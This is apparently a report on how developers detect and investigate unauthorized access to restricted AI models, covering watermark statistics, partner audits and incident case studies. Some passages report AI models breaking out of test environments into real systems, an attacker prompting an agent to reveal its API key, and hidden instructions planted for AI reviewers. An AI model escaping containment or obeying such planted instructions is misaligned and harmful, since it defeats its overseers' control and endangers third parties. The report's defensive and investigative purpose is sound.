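Detection rates vary widely with the scheme and the text. Luan and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Sander and colleagues tested TextSeal on answers in five languages, averaging about 150 tokens, and detected 63.3% of the marked answers at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Unlike the red-green scheme, TextSeal does not strengthen its mark by favouring certain words.

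OpenAI published figures for its watermarking scheme, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, with a target false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

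Bahri and Wieting expect a watermark to be easier to detect in a dreamy haiku about a Californian trail than in an answer to "Where is Mount Whitney?", because the question has far fewer good answers and the response is therefore more predictable. On the most predictable fifth of their test prompts, the watermark alone gave an accuracy of 75%. Adding a classifier they had trained to recognise the model's style raised the accuracy to over 95%.

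Predictability is a particular problem for restricted models with strong hacking skills, because their most worrying output may be code. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company does not apply the mark where a different token would break the program, so code generally carries less of it. Comments in the code can carry the mark, but anyone can delete them.

Editing weakens a watermark more than in proportion to the number of words changed, because each test depends on several tokens in a row. Suppose the detector looks at each token and the two before it, and someone replaces a random quarter of the tokens. About 42% of the groups of three would remain intact (0.75³). In the 200-token example, the surplus of 30 green tokens would fall to about 13, and *z* would fall from 4.2 to 1.8. About 1 in 27 unmarked texts would score that high.

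In OpenAI's tests, changing a quarter of the words also sharply reduced detection, to only 17% of passages. Paraphrasing substantially weakened every scheme that Luan and colleagues tested. According to Anthropic, light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but a full rewrite will.

The same figures determine how much weight a failed detection deserves. If a detector finds 80% of marked passages and has a false positive rate of 1%, a failed detection has a likelihood ratio of about 0.2 (0.20 / 0.99), so it is fair evidence that the text is unmarked. If the detection rate falls to 17%, the ratio is about 0.84, and a failed detection is very weak evidence.

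A watermarked passage inside a longer document is easier to detect when sections of the document are also tested separately. Sander and colleagues put a 400-token marked passage into unmarked Wikipedia text. Testing only the whole document stopped working at about 4,000 tokens, but a method that also tested separate sections still found the passage in a document of 12,000 tokens. Because that method runs many tests on one document, each test requires stronger evidence.

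### Which developers mark their text

Text watermarks spread quickly in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to make AI-generated text identifiable by machines. The rule applied to new models from 2 August, and developers had until 2 December to make older ones comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). The accompanying code of practice excludes texts under 200 tokens, the United Nations University notes.

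| Developer | Marked text | Who can use the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Output of most current Claude models worldwide, including through cloud companies | Eligible organisations, such as regulators, police, media and researchers |
| Google | Output of Gemini | People who upload the text to a portal that Google runs |
| OpenAI | Output of some models when customers of its developer platform turn the mark on; eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU, under a rollout it announced on 5 October | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

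The policy institute CEPA also lists Anthropic and Google among the companies that mark text. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 among the marked models, but not Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the watermark four months after the Discord group reportedly used Mythos Preview, so the lack of a mark in the group's outputs would not be evidence against its claim. Text from Mythos 5 may also be unmarked if the model wrote it before Anthropic added watermarking support.

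A larger problem for an investigation into a restricted model is that a match may not show which Claude model produced the text. Anthropic describes a match only as a sign that Claude was probably involved, and does not say that its Mythos models have a separate key. If they share a key with the public models, the detector cannot distinguish Mythos 5 text from Fable 5 text. A developer could solve this by giving each restricted model its own key, but it would then have to test each suspicious text against several keys.

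Outsiders also cannot yet calculate how strong a match with Claude's watermark is as evidence. In August, The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no figures for false positives or missed watermarks.

### Marks that identify an account

Claude's watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or conversation. OpenAI's detector does not identify users either. A developer that wanted to trace accounts could give each one its own key, then test a suspicious text against all the keys to see which one matches. Researchers have also designed watermarks that encode a short message, which could be an account number.

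Testing many keys creates many opportunities for a false match. If each test has a false positive rate of *f*, the chance that an unmarked text matches at least one of *k* independent keys is 1 − (1 − f)^k:

| Keys tested | Each test has a 1% false positive rate | Each test has a 1 in 90,000 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.001% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.1% |

With 1,000 keys and a 1% false-positive rate for each test, an unmarked text would match about ten innocent accounts on average. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the developer can tighten each test to a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. For a 200-token text with half the vocabulary green, a match would then require 131 green tokens instead of 117. The stricter test will still catch most watermarked texts that are long and intact, but it will miss more of the short or edited ones.

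The correction has to account for the number of texts as well as the number of keys. If the developer scanned ten million unmarked web pages for 1,000 keys, with a false-match rate of 1 in 90,000 for each key on each page, it would get about 110,000 false matches. An investigator who already suspects one vendor should test only that vendor's keys and decide which keys to test before seeing any results.

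Account marks also become harder to detect when users pool their outputs. Suppose several people contribute equal shares of a 400-token text. Under each account's key, 65% of the tokens from that account are green, compared with only half of the tokens from the other accounts.

| Accounts pooled | Green tokens under each account's key | z for each account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 230 | 3.0 |
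| 4 | 215 | 1.5 |

A threshold strict enough for 1,000 keys is a *z* of about 4.3, so on average the detector would identify the single account but miss both accounts in a pair. If each person contributed long passages, the developer might recover the marks by testing sections separately. When Sander and colleagues split 400 marked tokens into fragments and scattered them through an 8,000-token document, their method worked with up to three fragments but weakened with five, each about 80 tokens long.

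The opposite problem arises when many people use one account. If a reseller sends its customers' prompts through a single account, all the answers carry the same mark. If the reseller uses stolen keys, as Microsoft alleges Storm-2139 did, the mark identifies the theft victim's account.

Account marks would also let a developer recognise its customers' writing wherever they published it. Huang, Raffel and colleagues (2026) warn in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* that anyone with a general detection key could scan a person's public posts and learn which topics they use AI for. Their scheme ties each mark to a label, such as a topic or a course, and issues detection keys that work only for certain labels. The labels come from the content of the text, so the scheme would need changes to identify accounts.

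A developer that stores its model's outputs may not need an account mark. It can search the stored text for the suspicious passage, and a match identifies the request and the account. Dathathri and colleagues mention this approach and its privacy drawback, which is that the developer must keep everything the model writes. Anthropic's 30-day rule for Mythos-class models already requires that storage for most customers, so an investigator who finds a suspicious text quickly should ask whoever holds the stored outputs to search them before they expire.

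### Forged marks and disputed results

A false match can also be deliberate. Dang and colleagues describe attacks in which someone produces text that a detector wrongly accepts as watermarked, for example to blame a developer for harmful content. These attacks work only on some schemes and usually need many queries. Luan and colleagues showed that a person without the key can forge such text using a detector's results as feedback, and succeeded against all three red-green detectors they tested. If a watermark identifies accounts, a forger might be able to frame a particular customer.

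Limiting access to the detector makes a watermark harder to learn and forge, and Anthropic and OpenAI both limit it. A study for the European Commission (2026) includes this difficulty among its criteria for judging marking techniques.

Restricting the detector, however, means outsiders have to trust the developer's result. A developer accused of losing control of a restricted model has a stake in that result, as does a partner accused of leaking the model's outputs. A partner may also be unwilling to upload a confidential document to check it for marked text.

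Luan and colleagues' VOW system addresses both concerns. The developer first publishes a signed record that fixes the key and the statistical test without revealing the key. The partner then disguises each group of tokens and sends it to the detection service. The service returns the information needed to work out the colours, along with a proof that it used the promised key. The partner removes the disguise and counts the green tokens itself. The service can refuse to answer, but a wrong answer would fail the proof check. A third party with the text and the saved exchange can repeat the calculation later.

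The proof shows that the detector worked correctly on that text. It does not rule out a forgery, since a forged text would pass the same check.

### Traces in a model trained on marked text

A watermark can also provide evidence about distillation. A "student" model trained on marked text may become slightly more likely to use the words that the key favours. Sander and colleagues report that TextSeal's mark passes into student models this way and call such marks "radioactive".

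The test resembles the one for a single text:

1. The developer sends prompts to the suspected student model and collects a large number of answers.
2. It removes repeated combinations of tokens, so that common phrases do not count many times.
3. It scores the answers with its own key and checks whether the result is higher than chance would produce.

The sample has to be large because the trace may be faint. Suppose 51% of the student's tokens are green, when chance would give 50%. In a 200-token answer, *z* is only 0.3. In 40,000 tokens it is 4.0, and a score at least that high would occur by chance about once in 32,000 tests. The developer should also run the test on models that cannot have learned from its marked text, such as those trained before it began marking. If those models also score high, something is wrong with the test.

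A positive result would not show how the student's developer got the text. People publish marked text on the web, where other companies may collect it without ever using the model. The strength of the trace might help distinguish training on a few stray web pages from training on millions of collected answers, but only if the watermarked model's developer has measured how the trace grows with the amount of marked training data. If the restricted model shares a watermark key with public models, the trace also does not show which of them the text came from.

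### Planted markers and the Mistral leak

A planted marker is a detail that the developer gives to only one recipient, so that a leaked copy shows whose it was. Suppose a developer sends a technical guide to 200 partners and varies the wording in eight places, with two versions of each. This gives 256 combinations (2⁸), enough for every partner to receive a different one. If the leaker quotes a passage containing only three of those places, about 25 partners' copies would still match the quoted wording. Two partners who compared their copies could also find the differences and remove them.

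The best-known case of a marked copy in AI involves a model's files. On 28 January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described the files as a quantised (compressed) and watermarked version of an old model.

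Mensch did not explain how the watermark worked or whether each customer had a different one. It may have led Mistral to the customer, or it may only have confirmed that the model was Mistral's, and Mistral may have identified the customer through a confession or a short list of recipients. The case therefore shows that a company traced a leak of a watermarked model, but not that it used the watermark to identify the customer.

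A developer that keeps a restricted model on its own servers can put markers in what it gives partners, such as documentation, model names and network addresses. Partners have no copy of the model's files to mark. The Discord group reportedly found Mythos Preview by guessing its address from Anthropic's naming habits. If each vendor had its own long random address, a guess would almost certainly fail, and a request to one vendor's address from another vendor's account would show whose information had leaked.

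Hidden text can also catch careless users. Huang and colleagues describe how the organisers of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, hid instructions for AI models in the papers they sent to reviewers. This exposed hundreds of reviewers who had broken the conference's rules on AI use. But people who know about the trick can remove the hidden text before using a model.

### What a match proves

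A reliable match on an intact text of several hundred tokens is good evidence that a model using that key helped produce it. The model may not have written the original, because people also ask models to translate or edit their work. Anthropic says its mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A researcher could find a security flaw without AI, ask Claude to improve the report, and publish a version that carries the mark.

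If the watermark encodes an account, a match also links the text to that account. Like a log entry, the match does not identify the person who was using the account.

Even a match with a restricted model's key would not show that anyone used the model without approval. A Glasswing company might use Mythos to write a security report and publish it. A stranger could then copy three paragraphs into a forum post and claim to have produced them with Mythos. The post would contain genuine Mythos text, even though the stranger had never used the model. The investigator can search for an earlier publication of the same words. If there is none, an approved user may still have shared the text privately, so the investigator next needs to find the request that produced it and check whether its sender had approval at the time.

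## How can access through a partner or vendor be checked?

When a partner's engineers use a restricted model through an internal tool with one company key, only the partner's records can show who was logged in, on which machine and for what job. The developer therefore has to audit the partner and compare the partner's records with its own. The developer has no general right to search another company's computers, so it depends on the partner's goodwill or on a contract signed before anything went wrong.

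### The steps of an audit

1. **Preserve the records.** The developer sends the partner a written notice to stop deleting relevant records. The notice should name the systems, accounts and dates, because a request to "keep all relevant logs" may leave automatic deletion running on a system nobody thought of. Some cloud logs last only 30 days by default. The developer should save its own records first, since the notice may also warn a guilty employee.
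2. **List the approved people and machines.** The partner says who and what could use the model on the dates in question, including contractors, automated programs and staff who have since left. A list from before the investigation is much better evidence than a new one, to which the partner could add a name after the fact.
3. **Collect the partner's logs.** These include logins to the internal tool, job records, and records of who opened the place where the company stores its key. Investigators should ask for the raw files, not a summary, and compute a hash of each file when it arrives so that they can detect later changes.
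4. **Interview the users.** Investigators ask people to describe their use of the model before showing them any records. They also ask about things that logs tend to miss, such as a shared password or a key that someone pasted into a test script.
5. **Compare the two sets of records.** Investigators try to match every request in the developer's logs to a person and a job at the partner.
6. **Write down the finding.** The report should answer the questions of confirmation, scope and attribution separately, and list any missing records. If the partner has no login records from before May, a finding of "no unauthorized access" can cover only May onwards.

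Each step needs its own contract term:

| Step | Useful contract term | Likely problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | A minimum retention period for logs, and a duty to stop deletion on notice | The logs expire before the notice arrives |
| List | A dated register of approved users and machines, and a ban on sharing credentials | Nobody can tell who had approval at the time |
| Collect | A right to raw logs within a fixed number of days, with rules for confidential text | The partner sends a summary or refuses on privacy grounds |
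| Interview | A duty to make staff and contractors available | The developer hears only from the partner's lawyers |
| Compare | A duty to store the developer's request ID with each job | Investigators have to match requests by time and size |
| Report | Agreement on who writes the finding and who may see it | The two companies argue over the wording |

The terms also have to cover the partner's own contractors, because a vendor's promise to cooperate does not bind a freelancer who never signed it. Bloomberg's source on Mythos Preview had worked as a contractor for another company.

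### Reconciling the two sets of records

Suppose the developer's records show 12.4 million tokens on a partner's credential in June, and the partner's job records account for 11.1 million. The other 1.3 million tokens, about 10% of the total, need an explanation.

Nobody is likely to notice the gap of 1.3 million tokens on a bill. At the prices Glasswing members paid for Mythos Preview, those tokens would cost between $32.50 and $162.50, depending on the mix of input and output. But they could cover 260 requests, if an average request takes 5,000 tokens.

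Investigators first check that both companies counted the same thing. A partner in Seoul that ends its count at midnight local time stops nine hours before a developer that uses Coordinated Universal Time. The partner may also have left out of its count the standing instructions that its tool adds to every prompt. With 2,220 jobs in the partner's records, leaving out about 590 tokens per job would explain the entire gap. The two counts would then differ by the same amount on every job.

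If the counting methods agree, retries are another possible cause. A program that gets no answer in time may send its request again. If the model had already processed the first attempt, the developer counts the tokens twice while the partner records one job. Retries could explain all 1.3 million tokens only if the program had sent about 12% of jobs twice (260 / 2,220). The developer can check for retries because each should have the same input length as the first attempt and follow it closely.

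Engineers also run tests outside the system that records jobs. An engineer who says the requests were part of such a test should be able to produce the test script, and the requests should have come from a machine on the approved list.

The investigation might end like this:

| Explanation | Tokens | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Retries | 0.7 million | Same input length as a recorded job, sent from the same machine shortly afterwards |
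| Unrecorded tests | 0.3 million | A listed test machine, and scripts that match the requests |
| Jobs near the end of the month | 0.1 million | Matching entries in the partner's records for the next month |
| None yet | 0.2 million | None |

The last row represents about 40 requests. If they came from the internal tool's server, a logging fault is a plausible cause. If they came from a network the partner does not recognise, and no engineer was logged in at the time, they are strong evidence of unauthorized access.

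Subtracting one total from the other can understate the gap. Suppose the partner's 11.1 million tokens include 0.5 million for jobs that crashed before they reached the developer. The remaining jobs account for only 10.6 million, so the true gap is 1.8 million rather than 1.3 million. Investigators should therefore match individual requests wherever the records allow.

A perfect match does not rule out unauthorized access either. If an engineer lends a colleague her login to the internal tool, the colleague's work will create ordinary job records and the totals will still match. Only login records and interviews are likely to show that the colleague used her login.

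### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. This followed the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems from a third party's evaluation environment. Anthropic asked every such organisation to commit to them, and resumed outside cyber evaluations with the practices in place. For cyber evaluations, testers should:

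- run the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that by default can connect only to the model's API, and keep the API keys outside it;
- verify this setup before every evaluation;
- have the model try to escape beforehand, under close human supervision;
- confirm that each task is solvable, because a model with an impossible task may go looking for another way to finish it;
- state in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed;
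- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity live, and stop the run if it goes out of scope.

The published practices are meant to contain the model, not to check who is using it, though some could still help an audit. Keeping a key outside the sandbox makes it harder for the model to copy, and a written scope for a test makes it easier for investigators to match requests to that test. But the practices do not include a register of users, a minimum retention period for logs or a right to inspect them. They would probably not have stopped a worker from sharing access, which reportedly happened in the vendor environment for Mythos Preview.

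Anthropic said it was also developing practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which runs without cyber safeguards too. Those partners use the model in their daily work, so a register of users would matter more for them than for a team running a fixed set of tests.

### What OpenAI learned from Mixpanel, and when

A developer may have to wait for a vendor's evidence even when both companies agree that a breach happened. OpenAI had to wait after an attacker exported some of Mixpanel's data in November 2025. Mixpanel is an analytics company that tracked how people used the website for OpenAI's developer platform. The attacker did not get access to a model.

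| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 November 2025 | Mixpanel detects a "smishing" campaign (phishing by text message) |
| 9 November | Mixpanel becomes aware that an attacker has exported a dataset, by OpenAI's account |
| Not published | Mixpanel tells OpenAI that it is investigating |
| 25 November | Mixpanel gives OpenAI the affected dataset |
| 26 November | OpenAI announces the incident |
| 27 November | Mixpanel announces it |
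| 19 December | OpenAI corrects its description of who was affected |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025). The first is from Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident*, and The Record reported the date of Mixpanel's announcement. The 8 and 9 November dates can both be right, since Mixpanel may have noticed the phishing a day before it noticed the export.

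OpenAI got the dataset 16 days after Mixpanel learned of the export, and announced the incident a day later. Until then, OpenAI could not check for itself which of its users were in the dataset. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. Under Anthropic's rule, Mythos-class prompts are kept for 30 days. A similar delay in a case of unauthorized access would take up more than half of that period, and much of the text could be deleted before investigators saw it.

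OpenAI reviewed the dataset itself, stopped using Mixpanel and said it was raising its security requirements for all vendors. Its first announcement described the affected people as users of its API. The December correction added a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the developer platform. According to OpenAI, these people had been notified with everyone else, so the mistake was in the public description.

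OpenAI depended on Mixpanel's investigation to learn what had happened inside Mixpanel. Mixpanel reviewed the login, session and export logs of the affected accounts and told customers that anyone who had not heard from it was unaffected.

A customer should be careful about treating the lack of a breach notice as reassurance. In August 2025, after a breach at the vendor Salesloft Drift, the software company Elastic received no notice that it was affected. It investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

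### When approved testers share their access

Several hundred artists had early access to Sora, OpenAI's video model, before its release. On 26 November 2024, some of them gave the public a way to use it. TechCrunch reported that they had built a web page that ran on their authentication tokens, the credentials that identified them to OpenAI. Anyone could type a description and get a video of up to ten seconds.

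The artists were protesting. In an open letter, PR Puppets' *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, they complained that their testing was unpaid and that OpenAI was "art washing", or using them to advertise Sora to other artists. OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary.

The access was unusually easy to confirm because the testers announced what they had done, a TechCrunch reporter tried the page, and most of the videos that users posted carried OpenAI's visible watermark. Strangers had used the approved testers' tokens without being approved themselves.

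The scope was harder for OpenAI to establish. Its servers would have received the strangers' requests under the testers' tokens, so OpenAI could not have identified the people who typed the prompts from its records alone. Any record of visitors to the web page would have been with Hugging Face, the model-sharing site that hosted it, or with the protesters. Elwes (2024), in *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction*, a site connected with the protest, put the total at 217 videos in three hours. OpenAI could have checked that number by counting the requests under the tokens.

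After those three hours, OpenAI shut off early access for all the artists, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, quoted a spokesperson who said the company had paused access "while we look into this". Revoking only the tokens behind the web page would have been fairer, but OpenAI could not at first rule out that other testers would join in.

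According to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024), OpenAI's short public summary of the testers' duties said they had to use the tool responsibly and keep confidential details secret. A token is arguably a confidential detail, but an explicit ban on sharing tokens would be harder to dispute.

### The South Korean telecom company

In June 2026 US officials objected to one of the partners Anthropic had approved. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report of 15 June. Anthropic had given the administration a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later said it had given access to about 50 more, but took several days to supply their names. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China.

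The allegation came from two anonymous White House officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. Neither article describes evidence for the suspected links or reports an allegation that someone in China had used Mythos.

Wired then identified the company as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The carrier has some public ties to China, but they are small or old. It had seven employees in China and earned about $1.9 million there in 2024. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in China Unicom, a state-owned carrier, in 2009, but still has an interest worth about $17 million in a joint venture with that company. Tom's Hardware attributes the security concern to the parent, SK Group, whose other companies have extensive Chinese interests.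 These ties could be a reason for caution in approving a partner, but they are not evidence of how SK Telecom used the model.

SK Telecom said that the anonymous claims were unconfirmed and that there was no basis for linking it with China. Of the other two large carriers, LG Uplus said it had never applied for Mythos, and KT said an internal review had found no such issues. Anthropic revoked SK Telecom's access. A source familiar with Anthropic told the Post that it did so as soon as the problem came to light, while Wired reported that the White House had asked for the revocation.

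The accounts also differ on how close the government came to imposing export controls. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered controls at that point but held off once Anthropic had revoked the access. According to Wired, nobody threatened controls then. Both can be true if officials discussed the idea only among themselves.

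None of this was unauthorized access as this report defines it. SK Telecom was an approved partner and had announced its access on 4 June, as Digital Today reported. The officials complained that Anthropic should not have approved it. Even so, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models Over Security Concerns* (2026) states that SK Telecom "had unauthorized access".

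A separate suspicion, easily confused with this one, involves the Fable 5 jailbreak that Amazon had found. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s*, relayed a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of using it. Semafor did not know what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. This statement is hard to reconcile with the reported request to drop SK Telecom, unless the White House made that request without alleging that anyone in China had used the model.

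An audit could have tested whether anyone in China had gained access to Mythos through SK Telecom. It would have had only a short period to cover, because Anthropic offered Mythos to the new group on 2 June and revoked SK Telecom's access before the export controls of 12 June. Investigators could have compared Anthropic's request records for those days with SK Telecom's login records and list of approved staff, looking for users at other SK companies or in the Chinese office. The audit could not have settled whether a company with SK Telecom's ties should get Mythos, which is a question of policy.

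On 17 June, days after the revocation, Anthropic named SK Telecom among its local partners in an agreement with South Korea's science ministry. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Mythos and Fable were available to their respective users again, but did not mention SK Telecom. It is unclear whether SK Telecom regained access to Mythos.

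### The case for an outside examiner

A partner that investigates itself could lose its own access, and perhaps its contract, if it finds that unauthorized access occurred. KT's review of itself may have been thorough, but KT did not say in its published comment which records the reviewers had checked, so outsiders have little reason to give the comment much weight.

The developer has a conflict of interest too. If the reported access to Mythos Preview happened, the cause may have been a careless vendor, a missing permission check at Anthropic, or both. Each company would have a reason to blame the other.

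Mixpanel had a dispute of this kind with another customer, Pornhub. Pornhub said an unauthorised party had accessed its users' data, which Mixpanel stored. Mixpanel told Cyber Daily that it could find no sign of a theft from its systems, and that a "legitimate employee account" at Pornhub's parent company had last accessed the data in 2023. An examiner would need the parent company's login records to find out who was using that account.

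An outside examiner could compare both companies' records. Each company should hand over its records before it sees the other's. Otherwise, a partner that knows it has to explain 1.3 million tokens could falsely attribute them to retries. The examiner could also read the partner's confidential prompts and tell the developer only whether approved people had sent them, which would remove one of the partner's stronger reasons to refuse an audit.

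The two companies should choose the examiner when they sign the contract, because they are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute. They should also agree on the examiner's task. After its breach, Mixpanel hired a forensics firm to advise on containing the attack and removing the attacker, not to judge a disagreement between a vendor and its customer. For its July incidents, Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

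Using an examiner takes time and money, and a phone call may be enough for a few stray requests from a known test machine. The case for an examiner is stronger when a restricted model has received dozens of requests that nobody can explain.

An examiner cannot recover records that the partner never made. A developer can check for missing records in advance by choosing 20 recent requests at random every few months and asking the partner to explain who sent each one and why. If the partner can answer for only 12, its records need fixing before anyone has to rely on them.

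## How can an investigator find out how far the access went?

One confirmed unauthorized request gives an investigator a credential, a network address, a time and a model to search for. Searching for each can reveal other requests, which may involve new addresses and credentials. The investigator then searches for those, and continues until a search finds nothing new.

### Working outward from one request

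Suppose a developer confirms that an outsider used a partner's key to send one request to a restricted model at 3 am on 14 May. The search could widen like this:

1. Look at every other request on the same key. The investigator finds 60 that the partner cannot explain, sent from three unfamiliar addresses since 9 May.
2. Search all other accounts for those addresses. One of them also appears under a second partner's key.
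3. Find out where the keys came from, and list every other credential kept there. Both turn out to be in a settings file that a contractor left on a public website, along with four more keys.
4. List the models and services that the six keys could open, and search the records for each, including those that cloud companies hold.
5. Search back to the day the keys became exposed, which may be well before the first known misuse. If the file went online on 2 April, the search has to start there.
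6. Read whatever prompts and outputs survive, to learn what the outsider asked for and got.

A new finding at any step can restart the process. For example, if someone used one of the four other keys from a fourth address, the investigator has to search every account for that address too. A shared address alone is not enough reason to add an account to the list.

Meanwhile, the developer can state a minimum and a maximum scope. The minimum is what the records show, such as 60 requests over six days. The maximum is everything the six keys gave access to from 2 April until the developer revoked them. Further searching usually narrows the gap, except for periods whose records have expired.

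The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) described an incident that involved only public models. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer, behind a web app with a faulty login check that let anyone in. An attacker found the app, told an agent to reveal its API key, and used the key for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of model credits.

METR was slow to notice because it runs large evaluations and was used to heavy traffic and stray error messages. The developer had provided the credits for free, so METR had no bill to question, and it could not set a spending limit on the key.

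The attacker had also added their own login key to the cloud computer, so revoking the API key alone would have left them a way back in. METR shut the computer down and copied it, replaced every credential on it, and copied and wiped the researcher's laptop. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings and made its own assessment. METR concluded that the attacker had compromised nothing beyond the one API key. The researcher had no access to non-public models, which limited how far the attacker's access could have gone.

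In May, the most that attackers could have accessed was more worrying. They were probing METR's public systems, and a bug in one of them exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data to anyone who worked out how to exploit it. METR had intended the database to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but it also contained some sensitive data by mistake. The attackers had probed the faulty endpoint in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug, and thought it highly unlikely that they could have exploited it and found the sensitive data without triggering any error messages. This argument is reasonable because it relies on the absence of traces that an attacker would probably have left, as well as on the lack of any record of a download.

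### How Okta's first count went wrong

Okta sells login systems to other companies. In autumn 2023 an intruder used a service account's password to get into its customer support system. Some customers had uploaded recordings of their browser traffic, which contained session tokens (temporary credentials that let whoever holds them continue someone else's login).

Bradbury (2023) explained in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* why Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads for 14 days. 1Password, a customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta initially suspected that 1Password had its own malware or phishing problem. BeyondTrust, another customer, reported suspicious activity on 2 October.

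The investigators looked at who had opened support cases, then checked the log entries linked to those cases. Opening a file from within a case creates such an entry, but the intruder had opened files from a separate Files tab, which creates a different type of entry with a different ID. The investigators therefore missed the downloads, even though they were in the log.

On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta a suspicious network address. Okta found the service account on 16 October by searching for that address, and disabled the account the next day. It counted 134 customers whose files the intruder had accessed, less than 1% of its customers. The intruder had used stolen tokens to hijack sessions at five of the 134.

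On 18 October, Bradbury's team noticed that the log was missing the intruder's final hours because some data had arrived late. Repeating the query revealed more downloaded files. Investigators who search soon after an event should therefore repeat the search a few days later.

On 29 November, Okta announced that the intruder had also taken the names and email addresses of nearly all its support users. Okta had more than 18,000 customers, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2023). For almost 97% of the users, the only contact details exposed were a name and an email address. Customers in two US government environments were not affected because they used a separate support system.

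This time the overlooked evidence was the size of a file. Okta's investigators knew the intruder had downloaded a particular report, so they generated it themselves to see what it contained. When they recreated the intruder's reports in November, they saw that the intruder's file was larger than the one from their first investigation, according to Bradbury's statement in Duo. SC Media explained that the intruder had run the report without its filters, so it listed every support user. Comparing the two file sizes in October would probably have exposed the mistake.

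In Okta's October 2023 breach, the intruder accessed support files from 134 customers and took contact details from nearly all of Okta's customers. Okta's original figure of 1% counted only the customers whose support files were accessed, so it was too low as a count of everyone affected (Axios, *Okta says nearly all customers affected in October breach, not 1%*, 2023). Stroz Friedberg, a forensics firm that Okta later hired to investigate independently, found no evidence of further malicious activity.

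For model access, the equivalent check is to compare the stored text with the billed token counts.

### Cutting off access or watching for longer

The intruder at Okta kept access for more than two weeks after the first customer complained. Cloudflare, one of the five customers with hijacked sessions, urged Okta to act immediately on reports of a compromise. Cloudflare also said the access lasted until at least 18 October, a day after Okta said it had disabled the account. The access stayed open because Okta had not yet found the account it needed to disable, not because it was watching the intruder.

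A developer that has found the credential can revoke it immediately or leave it working and record what the outsider does next. A few more days of traffic could reveal a second user or an unknown address. If the developer revokes the key, an outsider who has several may switch to another, as may have happened in the Storm-2139 case, where more stolen keys appeared soon after Microsoft revoked the first.

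While the developer watches, the model keeps answering. Someone who sends 40 requests a day would get 120 more answers during three days of observation. Any of them could be working attack code, and the developer would have knowingly allowed it. If the model is restricted because its answers can do harm, the developer should usually cut off access first. Watching is easier to justify if the outsider is asking for simple websites and the existing records leave an important question open, such as whether other keys were stolen.

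Before revoking anything, the developer should save its logs, which usually takes little time. It should then revoke all the credentials from the same source at the same time, so that the outsider cannot switch from one to another.

The developer can still observe some of an outsider's activity after cutting off their access. A request with a revoked key fails, but the server can record its network address and the model requested. The developer could also keep the key working and secretly send the requests to a weaker public model, much as Fable 5 already passes some questions to a different model. The outsider might notice the worse answers, but until then the developer would see what they were asking for.

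When attackers targeted METR in May, it turned off nearly all its public services and its own staff's access to sensitive data while it determined the scope of the attack. This is disruptive, but it works even when nobody knows which credential or system is the weak point. Turning things back on was harder. After a few days, METR restored an endpoint with a bug it had not noticed, and it learned of the bug only when an independent researcher reported it. The attackers did not try that endpoint again.

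### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic's 2026 review of its test records examined whether its own models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That is a different question from unauthorized access to a model, but the practical problem was similar because Anthropic had to find a few serious cases in a huge number of records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
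| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models broke out of a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular, the company whose test environment was involved, and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes the three incidents |
| August | It discovers that the search missed some transcripts, and finds a fourth incident in them |
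| 9 September | It publishes the fourth incident and the results of a wider search |

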